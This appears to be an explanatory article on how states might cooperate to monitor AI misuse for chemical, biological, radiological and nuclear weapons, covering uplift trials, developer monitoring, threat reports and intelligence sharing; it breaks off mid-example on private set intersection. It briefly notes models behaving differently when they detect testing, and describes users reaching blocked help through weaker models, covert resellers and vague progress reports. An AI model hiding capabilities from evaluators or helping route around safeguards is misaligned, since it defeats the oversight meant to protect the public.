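# Cooperation between states on monitoring AI misuse for weapons of mass destruction

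## What is the danger, and why would states watch for it together?

Cooperation between states on monitoring AI misuse for weapons of mass destruction means that governments warn one another when someone tries to make such a weapon with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and agree on precautions against it. Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often called CBRN by specialists. Governments have tried to restrain these weapons by agreement for a century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from even developing biological weapons. AI adds a new worry that a private person who could never have built such a weapon alone might now get expert help from a chatbot.

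*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a 2023 briefing for officials in Washington. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Because he was already an expert, the demonstration could not show how much the chatbot had added. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as a web search. Most of the dispute about the danger is over how large the uplift is and who gets it.

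A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Customers usually access such a model through an account with its developer, who can refuse a request or close the account. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run by downloading its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. The developer can't see how people use these downloaded copies.

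The word "safeguards" has two meanings. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring of use that keep an AI system from helping with weapons. Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. Some norms rest on treaties and others on habit or public declarations, so a state that breaks one may damage its reputation without breaking any law.

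### Who might try

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist organisation or a lone attacker. States can cooperate most easily against non-state actors, because almost no government wants them to succeed. If one country's authorities learn that somebody in another country is asking a model how to make a nerve agent, the second country will normally want to know, and its police can act.

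A group backed by a state is harder to deal with. The state may provide money, materials or a laboratory, or may ignore what the group is doing. A warning to that state's government could reach the group, so countries with evidence have to keep it from that government and share it only with partners they trust. They also have to work out who is backing the group, which is slow and often produces only a probable answer.

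If a state misuses AI in its own weapons programme, it would have to report itself. A foreign company can't stop the programme by closing an account, because the state has its own scientists and laboratories and may have its own models. Governments deal with such programmes through arms-control treaties, inspections, export controls and intelligence shared between allies.

Most proposals for cooperation on AI misuse cover only lone attackers and groups independent of any state. Rivals can agree to watch for terrorists without admitting anything about their own weapons programmes or those of their client states. The available tools also suit this purpose, since refusals, account checks and the screening of suspicious orders catch people who depend on commercial services. The restriction is sensible but hard to keep to, because a company that notices an alarming conversation often cannot tell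 whether the user is a curious student, a terrorist or a government employee. A channel that states set up only for reports about terrorists would therefore sometimes carry evidence about one of the states using it.

### How much AI helps a novice

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. AI also helps novices considerably with tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

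Making a weapon takes physical work, and the best evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work comes from a randomised controlled trial. Such a trial decides at random who gets the help, so any clear difference between the groups is most likely due to it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

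The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For each task, participants received a goal and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the protocol on their own. Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories routinely use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

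The main measure was completion of three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That is no sign of uplift, but nine successes in total are weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed one.

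In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, which ran the trial, also describes a positive trend short of significance.

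After the fact, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having cut the success rate by a quarter, or having raised it more than two and a half times. The upper end is useful for policy because it makes a tenfold effect of mid-2025 models on tasks like these very hard to believe. Before the trial, nobody had laboratory data on that scale to support this conclusion. A panel of subject experts and practised forecasters had expected more, predicting 27% success with AI and 12% without.

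None of this measures a whole plot, because the participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Those omissions, and a simplified DNA assembly task, made the work easier than an attacker's would be. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and might use the models better. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. In METR's post on the lessons of the trial, a member of the trial team concludes that nobody yet knows whether such experiments overstate or understate the real effect.

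#### What the transcripts add

Many readers took the trial as proof that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire only by practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that view. The competing explanation was that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. The difference matters because a new model can bring better advice within months but does much less to improve a beginner's hands-on skill.

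Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. Their analysis, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, appeared in November 2026. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which the participant must first choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and the right method for joining them, which needs no manual skill.

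Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 finished the task, 31 went wrong before their manual skill came into it, and 17 went wrong afterwards. In their last attempts, 27 of the 31 used the wrong pieces, and the other four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, 41% did. The original coding made nearly all the failures look like failures at the bench, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of those 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones.

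The 41% is an upper bound, because some of the 31 would presumably have failed at the bench too, and the people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Still, the reanalysis considerably weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on badly worded questions. The researchers think future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on better answers from models, and no one has yet observed novices using those answers.

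#### No repeat with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as yet to come. Time and cost help explain the delay. According to a METR post, the original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were doing the lab work. The post proposes running a trial every six months so that the results describe models still in wide use.

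Several tests in 2026 have examined models on their own, with mixed results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This is mildly reassuring, because an experienced user could supply the hint but a novice probably could not. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces a similar benchmark of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data.

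In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can operate the specialised software that biologists use to design and analyse proteins. This software normally takes expertise to use, so an agent that runs it on request would remove one more barrier to misuse. Many of the seven models scored around 80% when a question only described a function and asked for a suitable tool, but all did worse when the question involved a realistic research scenario. The agents could carry out basic operations with two such tools, but most could not do so consistently. The closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, often refused the riskier requests. This protection is much weaker with open-weight models because users can alter them.

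### What advisers and developers conclude

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a common view among governments. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it, and the published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations. It finds that advances in AI's scientific abilities have increased concern about biological weapons. It also finds that several companies added safeguards to new models released in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

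"Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "found". A company may be unable to rule out a danger because the danger exists or because its tests are too crude to tell, and the laboratory trial is compatible with either. Bengio and colleagues also warn that testing is getting harder because models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a developer might release a model without noticing a dangerous capability. They say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may commit them to measures that do not work, while waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed.

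Developers have to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, and they do so by setting capability thresholds. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In June 2026, it published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document reporting its tests of the models. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

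This is a company's verdict on its own product, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. But the first half of the verdict would not help sell the product, which is some reason to take it seriously. The verdict also concerns a different kind of person from the novice in the Boston laboratory. An earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, reported that in a written exercise, biologists with doctorates produced markedly better protocols with AI than with the internet alone, though even the best were not fully workable. No public trial has compared experts' laboratory work with and without AI. According to METR's post, such trials are difficult partly because expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and because success at something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The public evidence is therefore strongest for the people who start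 furthest from a weapon. Those with training, money or a sponsor start much closer, so a smaller uplift might be enough for them.

### Four kinds of weapon

The evidence is also lopsided because nearly all of it concerns biology, so one has to judge the danger from other weapons by what it takes to make them.

Biological weapons depend heavily on knowledge and technique, and these are what a patient expert adviser could help with most. The material can multiply, so an attacker does not need a factory. The attacker would still need supplies and laboratory work and, if starting from a genetic sequence, would have to order DNA from a company that makes it.

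A chemical weapon does not multiply, so an attacker who wants many casualties has to make a large quantity without dying in the process. The attacker also has to get ingredients that governments watch. AI could explain chemistry or help disguise a purchase, but the attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one requires comparatively little expert advice, and the obstacles are getting a strong radioactive source and the danger of handling it. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and normally only a state has the industrial capacity to produce either. An AI model might save a state's engineers some time on design or calculation, but it cannot supply a lone attacker with the material.

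Biology gets most of the attention because, of these weapons, only a contagious virus might let a very small group kill millions. Hersman and Nelson think this attention has become too narrow, with a fixation on what they call the "lone wolf virus terrorist" that leaves terrorist organisations and states under-examined. They also argue that testing an AI system for help with a pandemic virus indicates little about its help with a nerve agent or an explosive, because the technical steps are different. Some companies publish their results on pandemics but give no detail on chemical or improvised explosive attacks.

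Hersman and Nelson's opinion article gives no figures for its claim that less apocalyptic attacks are more probable. A developer with limited staff could reasonably answer that the worst outcome should come first. On monitoring, though, the objection seems right. Hersman and Nelson point out that someone who explores AI for a chemical attack may be practicing for a biological one later. A system that reacts only to talk of pandemics would miss that early sign. They add that AI could help people get around export controls and hide their tracks. This applies to every weapon on the list, including those that AI does little to help design.

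### Why one country is not enough

Hersman and Nelson also write that governments have classified intelligence about terrorists and weapons programmes, while AI companies have data on how suspicious users behave. Neither has all the relevant information, even when both are in the same country.

The split is worse when a plot crosses borders. Suppose a man in one country puts his questions to a model run by a company in a second, buys supplies from a firm in a third and plans to attack a city in a fourth. If the company monitors its users, it may notice an odd run of questions. The supplier sees an order that a university might have placed. Police in the man's own country may know him for some other reason but know nothing about his purchases. The government of the fourth country has the strongest motive to act but may have no information.

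Each piece of evidence looks fairly innocent alone, and plenty of students and hobbyists would produce something similar. Together the pieces could justify a visit from investigators, but only if somebody shares them across a border. A company that reports a user will usually report to the authorities it already deals with, and they have no automatic duty to tell the country at risk. If the man runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the company can't see what he does, and his order with the supplier matters more.

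Monitoring would have large gaps if only close allies cooperated. The most capable models come mainly from the United States and China, while users, suppliers and targets can be anywhere. Either government may at some point have information that the other needs, and a contagious agent released in one country could soon reach both.

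## What traces does misuse leave, and who holds them?

An attack with a weapon of mass destruction takes long preparation, much of which involves other people's businesses. Someone planning one with the help of AI would usually ask questions first, then buy materials, then do the practical work and finally attack. Different organisations hold the records of different steps. Later records are generally more alarming but leave less time to intervene.

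### From the first question to the attack

The AI company has the best view of the early stages of misuse. It holds everything the user typed (the prompts) and the model's answers, and normally also an email address, payment details and the network address from which the user connected. These records can show what someone wants to know and occasionally why. They are much less useful for identifying the person, since an account can carry a false name, and they don't show whether the person takes any physical steps. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, knows less. If a customer runs a model on rented machines, the provider knows who pays and how much computing they use, but it does not normally look at what they are doing with the model.

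Purchases leave the next traces. A DNA supplier sees the sequence ordered, the customer's name and institution, and the delivery address, and many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. A chemical supplier sees the product and the quantity. If the goods cross a border, customs officers get a declaration of the parcel's contents, sender and recipient. They can open parcels but have time to open very few.

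The practical work is the hardest part to see from outside. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution essay collection, Michael O'Hanlon replies to Chan that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprints that make arms control easier. Colleagues, relatives and neighbours are the most likely to notice something at this stage, and they may tip off the police. An intelligence service may hold intercepted messages or have an informant, but usually only if it was already interested in the person.

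Past cases involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, show that such work can surface late and by accident. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists the following cases, none of which involved AI. In February 2008 a man staying in Las Vegas went to hospital with breathing trouble, eight days before anyone found ricin in his hotel room. His cousin later received probation for knowing about the ricin. In 2011 a coffee can of ricin turned up in a foreclosed house in Ohio, and its maker admitted that he had produced it ten years earlier. In 2013 poisoned letters to a senator and to President Obama were already in the post when staff screening mail for the US Capitol and the White House intercepted them.

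If an attack succeeds, a public health laboratory may be the first to detect it, because it tests samples from the patients. Its results are little help in identifying who was responsible. If the disease also circulates naturally, they may not even show that anyone released it on purpose.

### How a developer notices misuse

The AI company's records come early enough to prevent harm, so much depends on what the company does with them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists several layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and threat intelligence. The classifiers run during a conversation. Offline monitoring reviews it afterwards, when software can compare many messages from the same account. For threat intelligence, human investigators read suspicious conversations, look for other accounts belonging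 to the same people and decide whether to ban them.

According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. It therefore looks for prolonged malicious use and does not try to block every question that might be dangerous. This is a sensible way to avoid blocking legitimate questions from students and researchers, but it works best when a plotter stays with one company and one account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to work with several models. In such cases, each company has only part of the pattern.

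According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, software flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, a human reviewer reads them, and OpenAI may tell the police if the reviewer finds an imminent threat. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense when someone writes that he will shoot his colleagues tomorrow, but it suits a weapons plot badly, because someone in the third week of learning virology is months from hurting anyone, and a warning would be most useful during those months.

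A company can also ban a user without telling anyone. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised that the company had not alerted police to an account it had banned in June. The case did not involve weapons of mass destruction, but the same failure to alert police could matter in one that did. A ban alone stops one model from helping the person, but they can carry on elsewhere, where the company can no longer see what they do.

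There is little public data on referrals to law enforcement. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from the summer of 2026. Over about a year, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons, and some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. In October the company announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned weapons.

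Companies also share information when the police ask for it. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. Police normally have to suspect someone before they can ask about him, so these requests mostly help investigations that are already under way.

### What the threat reports contain

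Developers also publish threat reports on selected cases of misuse that they have stopped. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between early 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) deal mainly with scams and covert influence operations, and none is about weapons. This doesn't show that there were no weapons cases to report, since the hundreds of users described by the Wall Street Journal were asking their questions during an overlapping period. Because companies choose which cases to publish, the reports can't be used to count how often misuse occurs.

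The main public evidence on weapons is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains five biological cases. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. Such research can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic was worried because the application suggested civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries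 Anthropic does not serve. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and the platform later sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

The classifier blocked the request as intended, but the block revealed almost nothing about the platform. The company learned about the platform only because people followed up.

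In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such work on the stronger models, so all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. No classifier stopped it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

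The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in official progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In the two toxin cases, it said it banned the users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A company can enforce such a rule without deciding what anyone intends, which helped here because the evidence of intent was weak. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

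Outsiders can't check these judgements, since Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions and withheld most of the technical details. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, argues for denying such models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing prohibited weapons. The five cases can't establish whether he is right about those programmes.

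All five cases involve trained scientists, most of them with links to a state. None looks like the lone attacker that most proposals for cooperation are meant to address. This may reflect where Anthropic's investigators looked, and a terrorist could be harder to recognise than a grant-funded laboratory. Even so, much of what a developer finds is material that one government would hesitate to discuss with another.

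The same publication describes six conventional weapons cases, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. They don't involve weapons of mass destruction, but the Yemeni case shows how much a developer can see. A group in northern Yemen was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the engineers were asking Claude why. Governments and UN panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

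### Suspects who used a chatbot

Criminal cases in which a suspect used a chatbot have so far involved explosives or ordinary poison. In January 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, killed himself just before his vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, so there was no trial. MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* cites police who said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the laws he would have to get around to obtain the materials.

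In May 2025 a bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and killed the main suspect, Guy Bartkus. Police then arrested Daniel Park on suspicion of helping to supply the chemicals. *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (NBC Los Angeles, 2025) reports that the FBI's complaint against Park cites records from an AI chat application that Bartkus had used to research explosives. Two months later, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Gann with making seven bombs. According to UNN's *Easier than buying gunpowder*, citing NBC News, Gann told investigators that AI had advised him on the ingredients, which he had ordered online.

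In a North Carolina poisoning case, a man found a note in his wife's handwriting that listed substances and doses, with a reminder to clear her ChatGPT conversations. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that the husband is suing OpenAI, which says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

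In these accounts the chats came to light only after an explosion, an arrest or a relative's discovery, so they served as evidence but not as a warning. The sample is biased, because a plot that a company quietly stopped would probably never reach a court or a newspaper. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that police were relying on the AI company to alert them.

### One plot in four countries

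A man in country A who wants to make a biological weapon might use a model run by a company in country B, order DNA from a supplier in country C and buy laboratory equipment from a dealer in country D.

The company in B sees six weeks of increasingly specific questions about viruses. Its classifier blocks some of them and passes the account to a reviewer. The reviewer finds no threat, target or date. Thousands of students ask similar questions. She closes the account. If she also writes to the police in B, they receive a report about someone who may be using a false name, is probably abroad and has committed no obvious crime in B.

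The supplier in C has an order that passes its checks, from a customer who says he runs a small biotechnology firm. The supplier might wonder why the firm has no website, but it doesn't know that another company has just closed the customer's account over questions about the same family of viruses. The dealer in D sells him a used incubator and a centrifuge. Both are standard equipment in any teaching laboratory, so the dealer has no reason to think about him again.

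Only Country A's police could go to his home. Its customs service has records of two correctly labelled parcels that arrived three weeks apart and were handled by different officers. Its police have an old complaint that he threatened a former employer, and its intelligence service has no record of him.

No one here has been careless, and no judge would allow a search based on any one of these records. Together, they show that a man with a grievance asked how to grow a dangerous virus, then had related DNA and the means to grow the virus sent to his home.

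Someone would first have to establish that the account holder in B, the customer in C and the buyer in D are the same person, which is difficult if he used different names and email addresses. They would also need someone to ask. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the United States has no pre-established mechanism for government and industry to share information about biological risks from AI. Sharing would be harder still for the supplier in C and the dealer in D, who would have to pass customer data to a foreign authority.

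### Why most alarms are false

The company in B could report every account its classifier flags and let governments sort them out. To see what would happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 500 million users and 50 of them are plotting an attack. The classifier catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 100,000, which would be excellent accuracy.

Suppose 50 of 500 million users are plotters, and an alarm flags 90% of plotters and one in 100,000 innocent users. It would flag 45 plotters and about 5,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be plotters. Most flags would be false because innocent users outnumber plotters by ten million to one, while a plotter is only 90,000 times as likely to be flagged.

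Suppose a second signal, held abroad, marks half of the plotters and one innocent person in 10,000. It could be a suspicious order at the DNA supplier in C. If the two signals are unrelated, requiring both leaves, on average, 22.5 plotters and 0.5 innocent people. Nearly everyone on the resulting list is a plotter, and neither country could have produced it alone.

The estimate is weakest in assuming that the signals are unrelated. People who ask detailed questions about viruses are often biologists, and biologists order DNA. If 10% of the 5,000 innocent people are biologists who also trigger the second signal, 500 of them stay on the list with the 22.5 plotters, and the share of real cases falls to about 4%.

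| Who gets flagged (invented numbers) | Plotters | Innocent people | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who triggers the AI company's detector | 45 | about 5,000 | 0.9% |
| Anyone who triggers both signals, if these are unrelated | 22.5 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Anyone who triggers both, if 10% of the innocent people flagged are biologists who trigger the second | 22.5 | about 500 | 4% |

The overlap makes the second signal almost useless. If the two signals were unrelated, a plotter would be 5,000 times as likely as an innocent person to trigger the second (50% against 0.01%). With the overlap, he is only about five times as likely to trigger it as an innocent person whom the detector has already flagged (50% against 10%). Governments would do better to look for a second signal that working biologists rarely trigger, such as delivery to a private home or to an institution that doesn't know the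 customer.

A list on which only 4% of the names are real plotters is still useful, because around 520 names are far fewer than 5,000 and a discreet call to a university would clear many of them. It would be a terrible basis for raids or arrests. Requiring both signals also misses more plotters, 27.5 of the 50 compared with five for the detector alone. The assumed 50 plotters may be far too many. With five, the share of real plotters in the last row drops below half of one per cent.

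### What stays out of sight

The calculation assumes that every plotter uses a monitored model, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer. Malicious users already combine monitored and unmonitored models. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation that used ChatGPT as well as locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could study the operation because some of the work went through its service. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher using Claude alongside a model on an internal network, and the Yemeni rocket engineers had already built simulation tools that worked offline. A developer can monitor such people only while they still use its model.

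Ordinary purchases are also hard to recognise as suspicious. Gann's ingredients were household chemicals. One of Anthropic's two Russian cases involved a procurement manager who used Claude to find suppliers and request quotes for goods with both civilian and military uses. The company found this activity particularly hard to identify because each request seemed "individually mundane". A supplier sees even less, because it receives only its own order and none of the surrounding conversation. If a plotter runs an AI model on his own computer and buys only common goods, there may be no suspicious record for any government to share until someone who knows him reports him or somebody falls ill.

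## What could one state tell another without giving away its secrets?

A government that holds a suspicious record has options between handing it over and keeping quiet. In the four-country plot, country B could give country A the man's name, describe his behaviour without naming him, check privately whether he appears on a list in country C, or give A's companies a tool that recognises similar conversations. These options differ greatly in how much they help and how much they reveal.

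### What would be worth sharing

The most useful information is often the most revealing. If police know who a suspect is, they can look up his purchases, talk to his employer or ask a judge for a warrant within hours. But if they knock on his door the day after he confided in a friend, he may guess who informed on him. A hostile government could warn him, recruit him or use the report as an excuse to arrest a dissident.

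The name may also be wrong. Canadian police once gave American authorities inaccurate information about an engineer, Maher Arar, without the usual restrictions on its use. In 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him, and a Canadian inquiry later cleared him. Sharing names straight from an AI company's detector would put many people at the same risk. With the invented numbers used earlier, B would expose about 5,000 innocent people to identify 45 plotters.

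A warning of an attack in progress needs much less detail. A place, a date and the type of weapon may be enough for the receiver to close a station or send antidotes to hospitals. A leak could cause panic or prompt the attackers to strike early, and a hostile receiver would learn that the sender has inside information about the group. Many governments would accept these risks to prevent a massacre.

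A government can describe suspicious behaviour without naming anyone, so it can send the description to many partners. For example, after Anthropic cut off the platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude, other companies could have looked for the same pattern of use without knowing who the scientists were. However, a plotter who read the description would learn what to avoid.

Sample prompts are more precise because a developer can run them through its own filters and see which ones get past, but they may contain personal details that identify the user. The model's answers are even riskier to share, since an answer that a filter should have blocked may contain usable instructions. A developer could usually test its filters with the prompts alone, or with similar invented ones.

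If someone finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, the developer needs the details urgently, but most other people don't need them. Anyone who learns of the weakness can exploit it until the developer fixes it. After the fix, the details are much safer to share, and other developers can use them to check for the same fault. Waiting for a fix doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

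The results of dangerous-capability tests would help another government decide which models need stricter safeguards. A government could share the scores without revealing much, but the methods behind them can give away a lot. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that techniques for getting the best performance out of a model could help a rival improve its own. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to build a model that has it.

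Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should hear about one. They are writing about joint research, but the point also applies to live cases, because two governments can agree on the form of a report without revealing what they would put in it. As a precedent, they note that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

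### How intelligence services share in practice

Intelligence services already have ways of telling others what they know while hiding how they know it. They start with classification, which restricts who may read a document according to the damage its release would do. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing* (Byman, 2025), based on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts, finds that American agencies often mark reports as closed to all foreigners by default, even when nothing in them would expose a sensitive source. Officers have a strong incentive not to share because they face harsh penalties for releasing something by mistake.

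Under the rule of originator control, whoever receives intelligence needs the consent of the state that supplied it before passing it on. Suppose a fifth country, E, told B about the man in A. B would have to ask E before warning A, even if B thought the warning urgent. The rule slows the sharing of intelligence, but without it E might never have told B, because a state will much more readily share a secret with one known reader than with an unknown number of later ones.

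A service can also write a second version of a report with the source removed. The full report might say that an informant at a chemical dealer overheard a customer boasting about poisoning people. The version for foreign police might say only that a named man may be trying to obtain toxic chemicals. The police can still investigate him, but they can't judge how reliable the claim is. If two services send them the same rumour from the same informant, they may also mistake the second report for independent confirmation.

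Much intelligence sharing is an exchange. According to Byman, the United States gives South Korea intelligence from intercepted signals and gets intelligence from human sources in return. States can also offer political support or military equipment in exchange for intelligence. Few countries have a leading AI company, so most cannot offer records of conversations with AI models, but they can offer customs records, knowledge of local suspects and the power to make an arrest.

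Byman also finds that intelligence services usually prefer to deal with one partner at a time. In larger groups they tend to circulate broad reports, because the member with the weakest security could compromise everyone. A worldwide exchange on AI misuse would probably have the same problem. It could send every member general descriptions of suspicious behaviour, but governments would still share names and details one-to-one with partners they trust.

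### Why biological information is hazardous in itself

Removing the source from a report protects the informant, but it doesn't make the rest of the report safe. A document explaining which change would make a virus spread more easily is dangerous whatever its source. Specialists call this an information hazard. The hazard is most serious for biological weapons, because someone who learns a dangerous genetic sequence may be able to order the DNA.

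If a government circulates a list of the most dangerous genetic sequences so that suppliers can refuse to make them, it also tells attackers which ones experts fear most. Sharing data about human viruses can also be hazardous, because AI models trained on it may get better at predicting how those viruses could change. Nobody can recall the information once it has spread.

But suppliers can't block an order if they have no way to recognise it. Several techniques try to address this by letting people use information without seeing it.

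### Comparing two lists without showing them

Private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries their lists share. They usually learn how many other entries there are, but nothing else about them.

Suppose B has e-mail addresses from banned AI accounts and C has addresses from suspicious DNA orders. They first use a shared rule to turn each address into a number. Each country then chooses a secret key and uses it to disguise the numbers. The method works because applying B's key and then C's gives the same result as applying C's key and then B's.

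Raising a number to a power has this property. In a toy version, B's key is 3 and C's key is 5, and both countries keep only the remainder after dividing by 47. An address with the number 12 becomes 36 under B's key, because 12 × 12 × 12 is 1,728, which leaves 36 when divided by 47. The exchange then runs as follows:

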